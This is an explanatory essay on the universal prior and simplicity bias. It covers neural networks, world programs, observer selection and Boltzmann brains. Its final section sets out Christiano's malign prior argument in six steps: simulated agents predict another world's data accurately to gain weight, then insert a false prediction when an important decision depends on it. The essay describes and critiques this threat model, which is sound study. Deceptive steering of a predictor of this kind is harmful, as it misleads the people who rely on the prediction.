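Here P(x) is the probability that a random input produces x, $\tilde{K}(x)$ is a computable estimate of the complexity of x, and a and b are constants that depend on the map, with a > 0. If a = 1, adding 20 bits of complexity lowers the bound by a factor of about a million.

We can see where such a bound comes from by using true Kolmogorov complexity. If P is computable, rearranging Gács's bound on the complexity of a random process's outputs gives

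$$P(x) \leq 2^{-K(x) + K(P) + O(1)}.$$

If the map is simple, K(P) is small, so a complex output cannot have a high probability. This holds even if the map is not universal. Replacing K with a computable estimate has to be justified separately, by how well the estimate works in practice.

There is no matching lower bound, so a simple output can be very rare. Suppose a map copies its 100 input bits to the output. Every output, including a row of 100 zeros, then has probability $2^{-100}$. The zeros have a short program, but that doesn't make them more likely, because the map only copies its input. On a universal machine, any output with a short program has a substantial probability.

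There may be many rare simple outputs, but together they have little probability. If we draw an output x at random from P, the chance that its probability is below $2^{-K(x)-k}$ is at most $2^{-k}$, because by Kraft's inequality the values $2^{-K(x)-k}$ for all outputs add up to at most $2^{-k}$. For k = 10, the chance is less than one in a thousand. In the copying example, almost every draw is an irregular string with a complexity of about 100 bits, so its expected probability is roughly $2^{-100}$.

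Researchers have observed the predicted pattern in RNA folding, in a model of tooth development and in Richard Dawkins's "biomorphs", computer-drawn figures generated from a few numerical genes. For functional non-coding RNA, according to Agrawal and colleagues, the calculated probabilities closely match how often the folded shapes occur in nature. This suggests that some shapes are common because random mutation often produces them, and not only because natural selection favours them.

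### Cubes that assemble themselves

Agrawal and colleagues tested the idea on simulated cubes that stick together. Each face of a cube has one of 31 labels and an orientation. Two faces bind if their labels form a matching pair and their orientations agree. A rule set specifies five types of cube. The simulation places one cube on a grid and keeps attaching others until no more can bind.

Of a billion rule sets sampled at random from more than $10^{62}$, only 1.7 per cent reliably produced the same finite shape on every run. The others produced shapes that grew without limit or varied between runs. More than half of the reliable rule sets produced a single cube, and the remaining 7.3 million produced about 200,000 distinct shapes.

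The probability of a shape fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose, whether complexity was measured by the smallest number of cube types that can build the shape, the smallest number of face labels, or the compressed size of its shortest known rule set. As with the two-state machines, a shape that needs few rules leaves much of the rule set free to vary.

Symmetry often reduces complexity because a rule set can use the same cube type in several places. The most frequent shapes were highly symmetric, and sizes that are multiples of four were unusually common. But shapes with the same symmetry can still differ in complexity. A rod of four cubes has the same symmetry as a square of four but takes more information to build, because its end cubes have to differ from those in the middle.

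An L-shape is easy to describe but hard for this system to produce. A straight rod of n cubes needs $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor + 1$ types of cube, and an L-shape of the same size needs n − 1. With five types, the system can reliably build a rod of nine cubes but no L-shape of more than six. A short program on an ordinary computer can draw an L-shape of any size, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low even when its probability in this system is zero.

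The complexity estimates come from the same sample as the probabilities, so rare shapes could look more complex than they are. If a shape appears only once, its estimated complexity comes from the one rule set that produced it, which may be far from the simplest. For shapes of four cubes, an independent solver found the same minimum complexities as the sample, but these are among the shapes the sample covers best.

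Simplicity bias also matters in statistics, because simple series resemble one another by chance. Two quantities that both rise steadily over ten years will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. Hamzi, Clausel and colleagues simulated two kinds of time series in *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) and found false correlations far more often among smooth, simple series than among rough or chaotic ones. They recommend reporting the complexity of two series alongside their correlation.

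### Neural networks with random parameters

A neural network computes a function that depends on its parameters, which are usually thousands to billions of numbers. If we choose the parameters at random, before any training, we get a random function. We can therefore treat the network as another input-output map, this time from parameters to functions, and ask which functions come up most often.

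The effect already appears in a single artificial neuron with one input x, which is 0 or 1. The neuron outputs 1 if $wx + b$ is positive and 0 otherwise. It can compute four functions: always 0, always 1, copy the input, and reverse the input. Suppose we draw w and b independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. Half of the time, b is larger in magnitude than w, and the sign of b determines both outputs. The rest of the time, the sign of w determines the output for x = 1, which matches the output for x = 0 in half of those cases. The two outputs therefore agree with probability 3/4, so each constant function has probability 3/8 and each of the other two has probability 1/8.

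The width of the bell curve makes no difference, and any other continuous distribution symmetric about zero gives the same result. The bias arises because both answers share the parameter b.

Chris Mingard and colleagues (2025) studied much larger networks in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Sterkenburg describes their setup. The networks were fully connected, which means every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. They used ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. Each network computed a Boolean function, which maps a list of yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no answer. Mingard and colleagues sampled the parameters at random and recorded how often each function appeared.

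They measured a function's complexity with a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens a string by finding repeated pieces. A function's probability roughly followed $2^{-\tilde{K}(f)}$, where $\tilde{K}(f)$ is this measured complexity. The result changed little when they drew the parameters from different distributions, and other complexity measures gave similar results.

A Boolean function of seven inputs assigns an output to each of 128 input combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ such functions. If they were all equally likely, a million samples would almost certainly contain no repeats. Frequent repeats of a simple function would therefore show a very strong bias toward it.

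Even with this bias, a random network may well compute a complex function, because complex functions, like long programs under the universal prior, are individually rare but numerous. Simple functions have an advantage once there are training data, because the data rule out most functions at every level of complexity, and each simple function that remains has much more weight than each remaining complex one.

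Ebtekar and colleagues see such findings as some indication that networks favour functions that are simple in the sense of universal computation. They cite a proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that, in wide networks, a disproportionately large share of parameter settings produce functions that a much narrower network could also compute. A random search for parameters that fit the data is therefore likely to find one of these functions.

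A narrow network differs from a short program. Small feedforward networks can encode small circuits, which compute an answer in a fixed number of steps, whereas a short program can use loops to run for any number of steps. Networks with recurrence and an external memory can in principle run any program, and transformers that write out intermediate steps come closer to this. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the bias extends to all short programs and whether it persists under the optimisation methods that people use in practice.

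### Training on the output of random programs

Researchers can also try to teach a network the universal prior. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) sampled random programs, ran them with a time limit, and trained networks to predict their outputs. The trained networks could then predict sequences from algorithmic processes that they had not seen in training.

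We can see why this should work by looking at what training rewards. If the data come from a distribution P and the network predicts with a distribution Q, its expected log loss is

$$H(P) + D(P \,\|\, Q).$$

The entropy H(P) does not depend on the network. The divergence D(P‖Q) measures how far Q is from P, and is zero only if they are equal. The best possible network therefore reproduces P. If P is the distribution of outputs from random programs run with a time limit, the best predictor is a time-limited version of the universal mixture.

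Peter Bloem (2025) trained networks on sequences from iterated random computation, then tested them on real-world data without further training. Larger networks predicted the real data better. This initial training also made later learning from real data faster.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed distribution over programs with one that changes during training. One transformer, the generator, writes programs in a tiny programming language, and another, the learner, tries to predict the bytes that those programs output. Both start from random parameters.

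Cowsik and colleagues rewarded the generator for sequences that would change the learner's parameters in a similar direction to the changes made over the second half of its training so far. Rewarding difficult outputs fails, because a program can make its output harder to predict simply by adding random bytes. Under their measure, random bytes get little reward because they cause changes in unrelated directions, and so does a sequence the learner has already mastered, because it causes almost no change.

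The tests covered text, images, music, speech and DNA. The learners' predictions improved with the amount of computation, following a power law, although no training update used natural data. Text and DNA did guide the choice of settings such as the learning rate, so the learners were not completely isolated from natural data. All the learners had fewer than 25 million parameters.

For comparison, they trained networks on programs from a fixed prior. They sampled each program by drawing random instructions until they drew the end marker, so shorter programs were more probable. These networks improved much more slowly than the self-play learner and showed little ability to learn a new task from examples. The self-play learner reached almost 100 per cent accuracy on reversing strings and recalling associated pairs.

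The programs help explain the difference. The self-play generator found programs for the Fibonacci numbers and for geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences within 512 rounds. Cowsik and colleagues found none of these among 164 million programs from the fixed prior, only programs for arithmetic sequences such as 1, 3, 5, 7.

One of the generator's programs for the powers of three has six instructions. There are 18 possible instructions and an end marker, so the fixed prior produces that exact program with probability $19^{-7}$, or about one in 900 million. By the standards of M, a program of about 30 bits is highly favoured, but a network that learns only from samples may still never be trained on it.

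This slow progress is therefore not evidence that the universal prior makes poor predictions. M includes the program for powers of three from the start, and a few dozen bits of data can be enough to raise its weight above that of its rivals. The network has to learn about the program from examples, which the prior rarely supplies. However, the most successful of these networks did not train on a universal prior. The self-play generator starts close to the fixed prior and is penalised for moving away from it, but still gains by doing so.

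Cowsik and colleagues suggest that natural data contain two kinds of information. One kind is specific to a particular world, such as the names of its cities, and self-play cannot supply it. The other consists of patterns that many processes share, such as copying and nesting, which a network can learn from artificial programs. On this account, the results show that patterns common in the output of useful small programs are also common in natural data. Networks trained on a more specialised source, artificial grammars, still predicted text and code better than the self-play learner, but they did worse on images, music and speech.

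Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the training data cannot be the whole explanation. A network could fit every training sequence perfectly and still respond to a new one in any way, just as $19^{16}$ functions fit the three examples in their earlier illustration. If it responds sensibly, something about the network or the training method must already favour suitable functions. They recommend studying how closely this bias resembles a universal one in networks that have not yet seen any data.

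### Do networks approximate a universal prior?

Sterkenburg argues that every computable predictor approximates some universal prior. If so, we learn nothing about a trained network by finding that it approximates one. The claim is informative only if someone first chooses the machine that defines the prior, as Grau-Moya and colleagues did when they chose a programming language for their experiments. The claim is then about that language, and we need some other reason to think the language is a good one.

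Sterkenburg applies this to the results of Mingard and colleagues. He accepts that the match between random networks and a compression algorithm is interesting and may be important. But he sees it as a discovery about one particular bias, and doubts that describing the bias as a stand-in for Solomonoff's prior adds anything. He thinks the useful next step is to find out which kinds of data the bias suits.

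Zenil and colleagues object to using Lempel–Ziv compression to measure complexity. It detects repeated pieces, while algorithmic probability depends on every program that could produce the data. For example, a short program can print the first million binary digits of π, but a Lempel–Ziv compressor can barely shorten them. If a network and a compressor both respond to repetition, their agreement shows only that they detect the same statistical pattern. A universal predictor would detect it too, so the agreement is consistent with a universal bias but is weak evidence for one.

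Some researchers argue that training a language model to predict the next word makes it approximate the universal prior. Zenil and colleagues reply that the training objective rewards matching the data and contains no term that weights programs by length. They accept that a network might still learn to do something similar internally.

Wan and Mei defend the stronger claim by turning a trained model into a family of programs. Each program uses the model to decode a compressed version of a text, so a model that predicts the text better gives shorter programs. The combined weight of these programs is a lower bound on the text's weight under the universal prior, and it rises as the model improves. But the bound may still be far below the true value, because many other programs could produce the same text. Their later argument about next-word predictions assumes that the bound is already close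 to that value.

Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 language models. They listed 177,591 simple rules for generating sequences made up of three digits, such as repeating a short block, and gave each rule a weight of $2^{-\text{length}}$. They then added to the mixture a counting method, which predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture that gives this method a weight of 10 per cent can lose at most $\log_2 10$, or 3.32, bits more than the method alone. After 24 digits, on its worst sequence, the best language model had lost 4.5 bits more than the counting method. The median model had lost 36.5 bits more and the worst 128.

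These figures show that the models do not behave like that particular mixture, but they do not rule out every universal prior, because M might fail the same test. M can do worse than the counting method by about the length of the method's shortest program, which could easily be more than 36 bits on an ordinary machine. A gap that grew forever would rule out every universal prior, since dominance keeps the gap bounded. Over 256 digits, the gap settled at between about 7 and 13 bits for three of the models and kept growing for three others. But 256 digits are too few to tell whether that growth would ever stop, and the results also depended on how the researchers presented the digits and on their decision to ignore all other outputs.

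A better test would use sequences that look equally random to a statistical compressor but have programs of very different lengths. Zenil and colleagues propose experiments of this kind. They also ran a smaller experiment, in which several predictors were given the first 16 bits of each of 48 sequences produced by simple rules and had to predict the next 64. A small transformer trained only on those 16 bits got 54 per cent of the later bits right, barely better than guessing. A predictor that searched 11,250 possible rules and weighted them by program length got 65 per cent.

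A third predictor, which gave equal weight to every rule that fitted the first 16 bits, did better still, with 75 per cent. The researchers had chosen equal numbers of sequences from four families of rules, so shorter rules were not especially likely to be correct, and weighting by length had no obvious advantage. The third predictor beat the transformer because its list included the right rules, as Sterkenburg's argument about dominance would lead us to expect.

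## What kind of world does a short program describe?

The rules in those experiments print digits directly. A program that predicts what a person or a camera will see may instead have to simulate a world and then extract the right data from it. M weights the program by its length, so billions of unobserved galaxies cost nothing if the same few pages of code generate them. (A speed prior would also charge for the computation.)

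### The parts of a world program

Suppose a camera records a string of bits, and a program reproduces the string by simulating the camera's surroundings. We can divide the program into four parts. The laws determine how the world changes from one moment to the next, and the starting conditions give its initial state. A third part supplies the outcomes of events that the laws leave open, such as the decay of a radioactive atom. The output rule then finds the camera in the simulation and turns the state of its sensor into bits. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, gives a similar list but counts the observer's location and powers of perception as separate items.

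M compares only a program's output with the data, so the output rule is essential. A program that simulated our universe perfectly but printed the positions of its particles one after another would differ from the camera's recording almost at once and lose all its weight.

### Why a universe can be simpler than a planet

A short loop prints every whole number of up to 1,000 digits, but most of those numbers take about 3,300 bits to describe individually. A lawful universe can be simpler than one of its planets for the same reason. The universe's program needs to specify only the laws and starting conditions, and it can avoid specifying chance events by simulating every possible outcome. A program for the Earth alone could run the same simulation, but it would also have to specify which planet to print and how the chance events that shaped it turned out. Describing the Earth directly would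 take a far longer program, since the Earth has about $10^{50}$ atoms.

Hutter guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity, including the 20 or so constants that physicists have to measure, would take about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, which is less than a small photograph takes up. He conjectures that the shortest version might be a tenth of that size, or 16,000 bits. Both figures are rough, and physicists have not yet reconciled the standard model with gravity.

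Some programs generate even more than our universe and are much shorter. Hutter's extreme example is a program that writes out the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on as one endless string. The string contains every finite pattern, including a complete recording of our universe, if that recording is finite. But specifying the recording's position takes as many bits as the recording itself, so Hutter calls this "a theory of nothing".

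Ebtekar and colleagues gave a library of every possible book as an example of useless background information. This is Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, where each book has 410 pages. A short program can print the whole library, including a book that contains the first 410 pages of whatever data we want to predict. But singling out one book takes about 6.1 million bits, because each page has 3,200 characters drawn from a set of 25.

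Reading most of the book doesn't help either. After 409 pages, $25^{3200}$ books in the library still match, one for each possible last page. In M, a program that prints the library and then selects a book is therefore a roundabout version of the hypothesis that the data are random.

A program that runs every computable universe in turn is more useful, but we still have to specify which universe we mean. We can do this by adding the program that generates that universe, which makes the total only a fixed number of bits longer than that program alone. Hutter concludes that this multiverse theory is nearly as good as the best physics anyone could find, but only if we add that physics to it.

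### A budget in bits

We can estimate how many bits a program needs to locate an observer. The figures below are illustrative and assume that the program already has a coordinate system. The observable universe contains about $3.6 \times 10^{89}$ cubic millimetres, so specifying one takes about 298 bits. Its past contains about $4.4 \times 10^{23}$ microseconds, so specifying one takes about 79 bits.

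| Part of the program | Illustrative cost in bits |
|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 16,000 (Hutter's lower guess) |
| One cubic millimetre | 298 |
| One microsecond | 79 |
| Following the sensor and decoding it | unknown |
| Unpredictable events | 1 for each fair coin flip that affects the data |

The 377-bit address specifies one spot at one instant. The Earth travels about three centimetres around the Sun in a microsecond, so a rule that kept reading the same spot would immediately stop reading the camera. The output rule has to follow the camera and turn electric charges on the sensor into bits in the right order. Nobody has written such a rule, and it could easily be much longer than the address.

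The address can be shorter if it uses landmarks such as stars and planets. Hutter sorts all the stars that have ever existed by when they formed, and estimates that specifying the Sun's place in the list takes 75 bits. Picking the Earth from eight planets takes 3 more, and picking one person from seven billion takes another 33, for a total of 111 bits.

However, the program then needs code that recognises stars, planets and people. Suppose it uses the Sun and the Earth as landmarks and then specifies a cubic millimetre inside the Earth, which takes about 100 bits. This shortens the spatial address from 298 bits to 178, a saving of 120 bits, or 15 bytes. The landmarks are therefore worth using only if the code that recognises them is shorter than 15 bytes, or if the output rule needs that code anyway to follow the camera.

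An unusual landmark shortens the program more. If the Earth orbited the most massive star that ever existed, a rule for finding that star might replace the 75 bits with about ten. Programs that locate observers here would then have about $2^{65}$ times as much weight, although nothing else about the observers would have changed. The malign prior argument concerns agents who deliberately put data where a short output rule will read it.

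Unpredictable events reduce a theory's weight only if they affect the data. Suppose a simulated world contains a million fair coin flips, and only 100 of them affect the camera's recording. A program that specifies every flip is a million bits longer than one without them. But $2^{999{,}900}$ such programs produce the same recording, and their weights add up, so the flips reduce the combined weight by a factor of only $2^{100}$. In general, if the theory gives the observations a probability $P(o)$, chance multiplies the combined weight by $P(o)$, which is equivalent to making a single program $-\log_2 P(o)$ bits longer.

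Specifying random outcomes can take up the largest share of a program's length. A recording of a million radioactive decays, each with a probability of one half, takes a million bits to encode under any theory that treats them as random. Hutter reports the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's suggestion that a small program generates all apparent randomness in physics. If so, M would begin to predict the decays after roughly as many decays as that program has bits.

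M also gives weight to programs that describe the data directly, without simulating anything. Suppose a world program is 20,000 bits longer than a program that only uses statistical patterns in the camera's images, but predicts the recording better by one bit per second. The two have equal weight after about five and a half hours. If the recording is short enough, M can give more weight to the program that doesn't simulate a world.

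### Counting the observer's location as part of a theory

Hutter uses these costs to compare theories of the universe. A complete theory, on his account, consists of a program q that generates the universe and a program s that extracts the observer's data from it. Among the pairs that reproduce all the observations so far, we should choose the one with the smallest value of

$$\text{Length}(q) + \text{Length}(s).$$

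If the theory is probabilistic, we add the cost of chance.

The history of astronomy shows how the two terms trade off. In a model with the Earth at the centre, the observer is easy to locate, but the planets follow complicated paths. Putting the Sun at the centre simplifies the paths, but s then has to specify one planet out of eight, which takes 3 bits, and convert positions into what someone on the Earth would see. The total description is shorter if the simpler paths save more bits than these additions to s require. Modern cosmology adds the 75 bits for the Sun, which Hutter considers tiny compared with the theory's gain in predictive power.

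The same test limits what a theory can gain by adding universes. Lee Smolin's theory that black holes produce new universes with different properties can explain why a universe like ours exists. But it predicts little about our observations until we specify which universe we are in, and Hutter would count that specification as part of the theory's length. He doesn't reject multiverses in general, since a theory with more universes can still be shorter overall if its laws are simple enough to offset the extra length needed to specify where we are.

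Hutter also tries to justify choosing the shortest theory. He treats all long programs as equally likely, as in the derivation of M's weights, so the simplest universe that fits the data has the largest share of them. Unlike the usual anthropic reasoning, this doesn't require deciding who counts as an observer. But Hutter simplifies the proof by assuming that observers see their entire universe, which makes s trivial. The proof therefore supports preferring short laws better than it supports counting the bits needed to specify an observer's location.

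### Observers with short addresses

Observers who have had exactly the same experiences so far may still have different futures. To predict what comes next, M has to divide weight among them, and it gives more to those with shorter output rules. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed using such weights as the probabilities of being each observer. This is known as UDASSA, for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011, after Dai had given it up.

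Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* applies the universal prior to observer-moments, stretches of experience too short to contain any noticeable change. The probability of being in one is its weight under that prior. Finney suspects that most of this weight comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and one that selects the observer. This is plausible but unproven. The shortest program might use the same bits for both jobs, or produce the experience in some way that nobody has thought of.

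UDASSA's main attraction is that it can handle infinitely many copies of a person. Suppose the copies are in numbered rooms, and the address of room n takes $2\lfloor \log_2 n \rfloor + 1$ bits, the length of a standard self-delimiting code. Room 1 has a weight of 1/2, rooms 2 and 3 have 1/8 each, and rooms 4 to 7 have 1/32 each. The weights of all the infinitely many rooms add up to one, and the first 1,048,575 rooms account for all but about a millionth of that. A world with infinitely many copies therefore has hardly more weight than a world with a million.

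Equal probabilities cannot do this. A rule that weights worlds in proportion to their number of observers has a related problem, because it assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many observers.

UDASSA also doesn't require counting observers when it is unclear how many there are. For example, a computer simulating a person might have wires two atoms thick, then split lengthwise into two computers with thinner wires. If the address picks out individual atoms, the total weight is the same before and after the split, so it doesn't matter when one person became two. But on this view the simulated person should also be willing to give something up to keep the wires from being thinned, even though they would never notice the difference.

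The unequal weights are hard to accept when there are only a few copies. With only rooms 1 and 2, the code above gives someone who wakes up an 80 per cent chance of being in room 1. The only reason for giving room 2 less weight is that its number has a longer code. Each copy should accept a bet that wins £1 in room 1 and loses £3 in room 2, because its expected value is 20p. If both accept, they lose £2 between them.

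Room numbers are unlikely to appear in the shortest output rule, so a defender can reject this particular bet. But then we need to know the shortest rule, because the answers depend heavily on it. Suppose a fair coin toss creates one copy of someone if it lands heads and two if it lands tails. A rule that gives each copy an address of the same length makes the probability of heads 1/3, while a rule that picks a random observer from whichever world exists makes it 1/2. We can't tell which of these rules is shorter, or whether some quite different rule is shorter than both.

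It is also unclear why the rule should select an observer at all. Finney acknowledges that the theory seems to suggest "you might be a table, or the number 3", and responds by considering only objects of roughly human complexity, a restriction that has to come from outside the prior.

Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, objects that nothing singles out one universal machine and that we do not need an objective measure over observers. He argues that decisions depend on the weights of the outcomes people can affect, and that these weights can simply express how much people care about each outcome. That may be a good reply for someone choosing what to do, but it does not help someone who only wants a forecast. A forecast must give some weights to identical observers with different futures, and anyone who predicts with M has already accepted the weights that its output rules provide.

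### Boltzmann brains

In a universe that lasts long enough, random motions of particles will occasionally assemble a working brain with false memories of an orderly past. Physicists call these Boltzmann brains, and most of them fall apart almost immediately. Some cosmological models predict that they vastly outnumber ordinary observers. If such a model is true and we are equally likely to be any observer with our memories, then we are almost certainly Boltzmann brains, and the memories we based the model on are false. Some physicists reject these models for that reason.

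Under M, the number of Boltzmann brains hardly matters. Suppose the output rule selects a region of thermal noise without regard to its contents, and the noise resembles random bits. The chance that a region matches n bits of memory is $2^{-n}$. On average, the matching regions together therefore have only $2^{-n}$ of the weight of such output rules, even if infinitely many regions match. Although a suitable brain certainly exists, specifying its location takes as many bits as describing it.

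An ordinary observer takes fewer bits to specify because the laws explain part of the memories. Suppose someone remembers a million bits, of which 900,000 record unpredictable events. A program that locates them as an ordinary observer must supply those 900,000 bits, the 377-bit address and the code for reading their memories. Both kinds of program simulate the same universe, so the bits that encode the laws cancel out. The ordinary observer has more weight unless the code for reading memories takes more than about 99,600 bits.

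Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the problem comes from starting without a bias toward some hypotheses, rather than from particular models of the universe. Anyone who starts this way has to reason like a Boltzmann brain, even in a universe that contains none. If every sequence of observations is equally likely, past observations give no information about future ones, and we should expect all apparent order to vanish immediately.

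Someone who treats every possible state of the universe as equally probable believes, in effect, that it has already reached heat death, the state of maximum disorder. Knowing the laws of physics would not help them, because the second law of thermodynamics keeps that belief unchanged. They could not rely on measurement either. To measure something, a physical system has to copy it into a memory in a known state, such as all zeros, and they have no reason to think that any memory is in a known state. Ebtekar and colleagues show that even being able to choose the laws would not help, as long as those laws obeyed the second law.

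In the most generous version, the person also has a gigabyte of memory whose contents they know. They can now measure some things, but their beliefs can never differ from heat death by more than a gigabyte of information. That is less than $10^{-13}$ joules per kelvin, far too little to support a belief in stars or planets. But with a universal prior, a small amount of data can support conclusions about a very large world. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that predicting many Boltzmann brains is not a reason to reject a cosmological model.

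This argument shows that physicists must have had some bias to learn any cosmology, but it doesn't show that the bias has to be M. David Wolpert and colleagues propose starting from partial information about the universe at the Big Bang and today. Ebtekar and colleagues reject this proposal because nobody directly observes the universe at either time.

In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) debate a more radical solution that Müller developed in *Law without law*. On Müller's view, a person is a pattern of information with no location, and a normalised universal prior gives the objective chance of each next experience. He therefore thinks it makes no sense to ask whether someone is an ordinary observer or a Boltzmann brain, just as it makes no sense to ask whether the number five is the fingers on the left hand or the right. We can still ask what the person will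 experience next, and Müller argues that experiences typical of ordinary life are far more probable, however many Boltzmann brains exist.

Müller can also explain why people seem to live in an external world. A computable world W, with a rule for locating an observer, gives a distribution $\mu_W$ over that observer's data. With probability at least $2^{-K(\mu_W)}$, the chances of the observer's experiences converge to those given by $\mu_W$. McQueen, who believes in a fundamental physical world, objects that the theory doesn't make clear what a self is. He argues that it doesn't work to say either that the self exists in addition to the patterns or that it emerges from them.

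We can use M to make predictions without accepting Müller's metaphysics. But if Boltzmann brains are the majority, most minds with our memories will expect an ordinary next second and be wrong. The prior doesn't make Boltzmann brains rarer. Anyone who thinks that probabilities should match the proportions of observers will see expecting an ordinary next second as the same mistake as the bet on room numbers.

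### If the world is not computable

The convergence theorems for M assume that a computable process, possibly a random one, generates the data. This allows space to be continuous and the universe to be infinite. Hutter points out that we can describe particles in continuous space by listing all points with rational coordinates and recording whether a particle occupies each one. He knows of no established physical theory that needs more than a countable description like this. The process that generates the list still has to be computable.

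Suppose someone finds a box that can always tell whether a program will halt, which no computer can do. *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (Finney, 2005) discusses a challenge, which Finney attributes to Dai, that the universal prior gives such a box a probability of zero, so we should adopt the prior as an account of reality only if we are absolutely certain that no such box can exist. Dai later worried that an AI built on the prior would never accept that uncomputable phenomena exist, whatever it observed.

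M could still predict the box's answers well. Suppose the box reports, in order, whether each of the first n programs halts. A computer can reproduce all n answers if it is given n and the number of those programs that halt. It runs them all in parallel until that many have halted, and the rest never will. For a million programs, specifying the two numbers takes at most about 80 bits, so M's total log loss is at most about 80 bits, plus smaller terms and a constant. The loss keeps growing as the list gets longer, because the answers are not computable, but M gets nearly all of them right.

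M would fail on other questions. The probability that a universal prefix machine halts when fed coin flips is a definite number, but its binary digits are algorithmically random. If the box printed those digits, M would do no better than guessing, losing about one bit on each, even though anyone who could use the box's method would predict every digit.

Dai considered replacing programs with descriptions in set theory, which can define many things that no program can compute. The same kind of problem remains, because someone has to choose a version of set theory, and the prior would still exclude a device that could decide every statement of set theory.

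M's guarantee against rival predictors still holds in an uncomputable world, because the bound that Ebtekar and colleagues prove applies to any data, even data chosen by an adversary. Their tape of background information may also be infinite and uncomputable, so programs can look up the box's answers if the tape contains them. But a designer who never expected such a box would have had no reason to put them there.

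## Could agents inside simulated worlds steer the predictions?

A program that simulates a world for long enough may produce intelligent life, and that life could affect the program's output. Christiano's 2016 malign prior argument is that some civilisations would do this deliberately. They would predict another world's data accurately to gain weight in M, then make a false prediction when someone in that world relied on M for an important decision. Nobody has turned the argument into a theorem, and most of the debate has taken place in blog posts and their comments. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025.

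### From a short program to a false prediction

Suppose people in our world use M to predict a camera's data and base an important decision on the prediction. We can set out Christiano's argument in six steps.

1. Some short programs simulate worlds with simple laws. If such a world runs for long enough, intelligent agents may evolve and come to control most of it.
2. The agents discover their laws of physics and find that a very short program on some universal machine would produce their world. They infer that anyone who uses a universal prior based on that machine gives weight to programs that simulate them.
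3. They look for important decisions in other worlds that depend on such a prior, and simulate those worlds to find out what data the predictor has seen.
4. They work out which simple output rules could read bits from their own world, and write the predictor's data where those rules would read it.
5. Programs that combine their world with one of these rules now match the predictor's data, so they keep their weight while less accurate programs lose theirs.
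6. When an important decision is due, the agents write something false. M gives the false continuation a high probability, and the predictor acts on it.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) illustrates the fourth step with humans as the agents. One program simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, outputs a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. We could make this program output any sequence of bits we liked by moving iron. The program has little weight because its output rule is long, but we could look for shorter rules. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbours, a short rule might output the state of one cell at regular intervals.

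For the last step, suppose the programs the agents control have 1,000 times the weight of those that simulate the camera's real surroundings. The ratio stays the same as long as both groups predict correctly. If the agents then write a 1 where the camera will record a 0, M gives the 1 a probability of about 99.9 per cent. The recorded 0 eliminates the agents' programs, but only after the predictor has acted on the wrong prediction.

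This is consistent with the convergence theorems, which limit M's total error but not when the errors occur. The false prediction in this example adds about 10 bits to M's log loss. If a 20,000-bit program reproduces the camera's data, the standard bound allows about 2,000 errors of that size. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) points out that agents inside a program could save their false predictions for when they matter most.

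### Why the program need not contain the plan

In Christiano's argument, the program contains only the simulated world's laws, its starting conditions and the output rule. The agents in that world decide when to switch from correct predictions to lies. Their decision follows from the laws, so the program needs no extra code for the switch. The tailored machine that printed ten zeros and then ones did need extra code, which made it longer than an honest program.

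However, the program may need extra bits to pick out a world whose inhabitants decide to try to influence M. If one suitable civilisation in a thousand does so, this takes about 10 bits. Christiano considers this small compared with the length of a rule that reads an ordinary camera. The agents can avoid the need for such a long rule by building something that a short rule would read.

Xu uses an imaginary programming language to show how a roundabout program can be the shortest. In "python^10", programmers have to type every letter of their code ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python has a command, exec, that runs text as code. The shortest way to write almost any long program is therefore to type each letter of "exec" ten times and put the rest in quotation marks as ordinary Python. Similarly, the shortest program for our camera's data might simulate a different universe, whose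 inhabitants simulate ours. If so, those inhabitants have some control over the prediction.

### Choosing whom to predict

The agents cannot predict every sequence well, because any probability they give to one sequence is probability they cannot give to the others. But they only need to do well on the data of predictors they want to influence. An address in our universe is far more likely to point to the inside of a star or a patch of empty space than to a camera, and the agents can ignore those places.

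The agents can also ignore unimportant decisions and predictors whose prior gives the agents' world little weight. Xu guesses that one decision in a thousand is important enough, and that between one in a million and one in a billion of the relevant universes use a suitable machine. On these guesses, the agents could give each remaining predictor's data a billion to a trillion times as much probability, which would save 30 to 40 bits.

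Christiano gives a more general reason to expect the agents to gain weight. Let q be the distribution of data that predictors receive when they use the prior for important decisions, and let r be any other distribution. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\log_2 q(x) - \log_2 r(x)\right] = D(q \,\|\, r) \geq 0,$$

so no rival has a lower average log loss than q. If the agents make their predictions according to q, their weight relative to any rival therefore grows or stays the same, on average, as data arrive.

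The average is over all important predictors, so the agents may still lose weight with a particular one. For example, a program that simulates our own world can do better than q on our data by the number of bits needed to single out our data within q.

### A sixteen-byte world

Xu tries to estimate how long a program for the agents' world would be, using the Game of Life as an example.

| Part of the program | Estimate | Basis |
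|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Game of Life | 4 to 6 bytes | The shortest of several known programs |
| Starting pattern | 8 bytes | A guess that 8 × 8 cells are enough |
| Output rule | 2 bytes | A guess |
| Total | about 16 bytes | Rounded |

Programmers competing to write the shortest code have written the rules in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. A friend of Xu's judged that the 6-byte version contains about 4 bytes of information. Xu uses the smallest figure because the agents can concentrate on predictors whose machine makes their world especially simple. The output rule might read one cell every N steps, where N is a huge number with a short description. Two bytes are enough only if specifying the cell takes almost no information.

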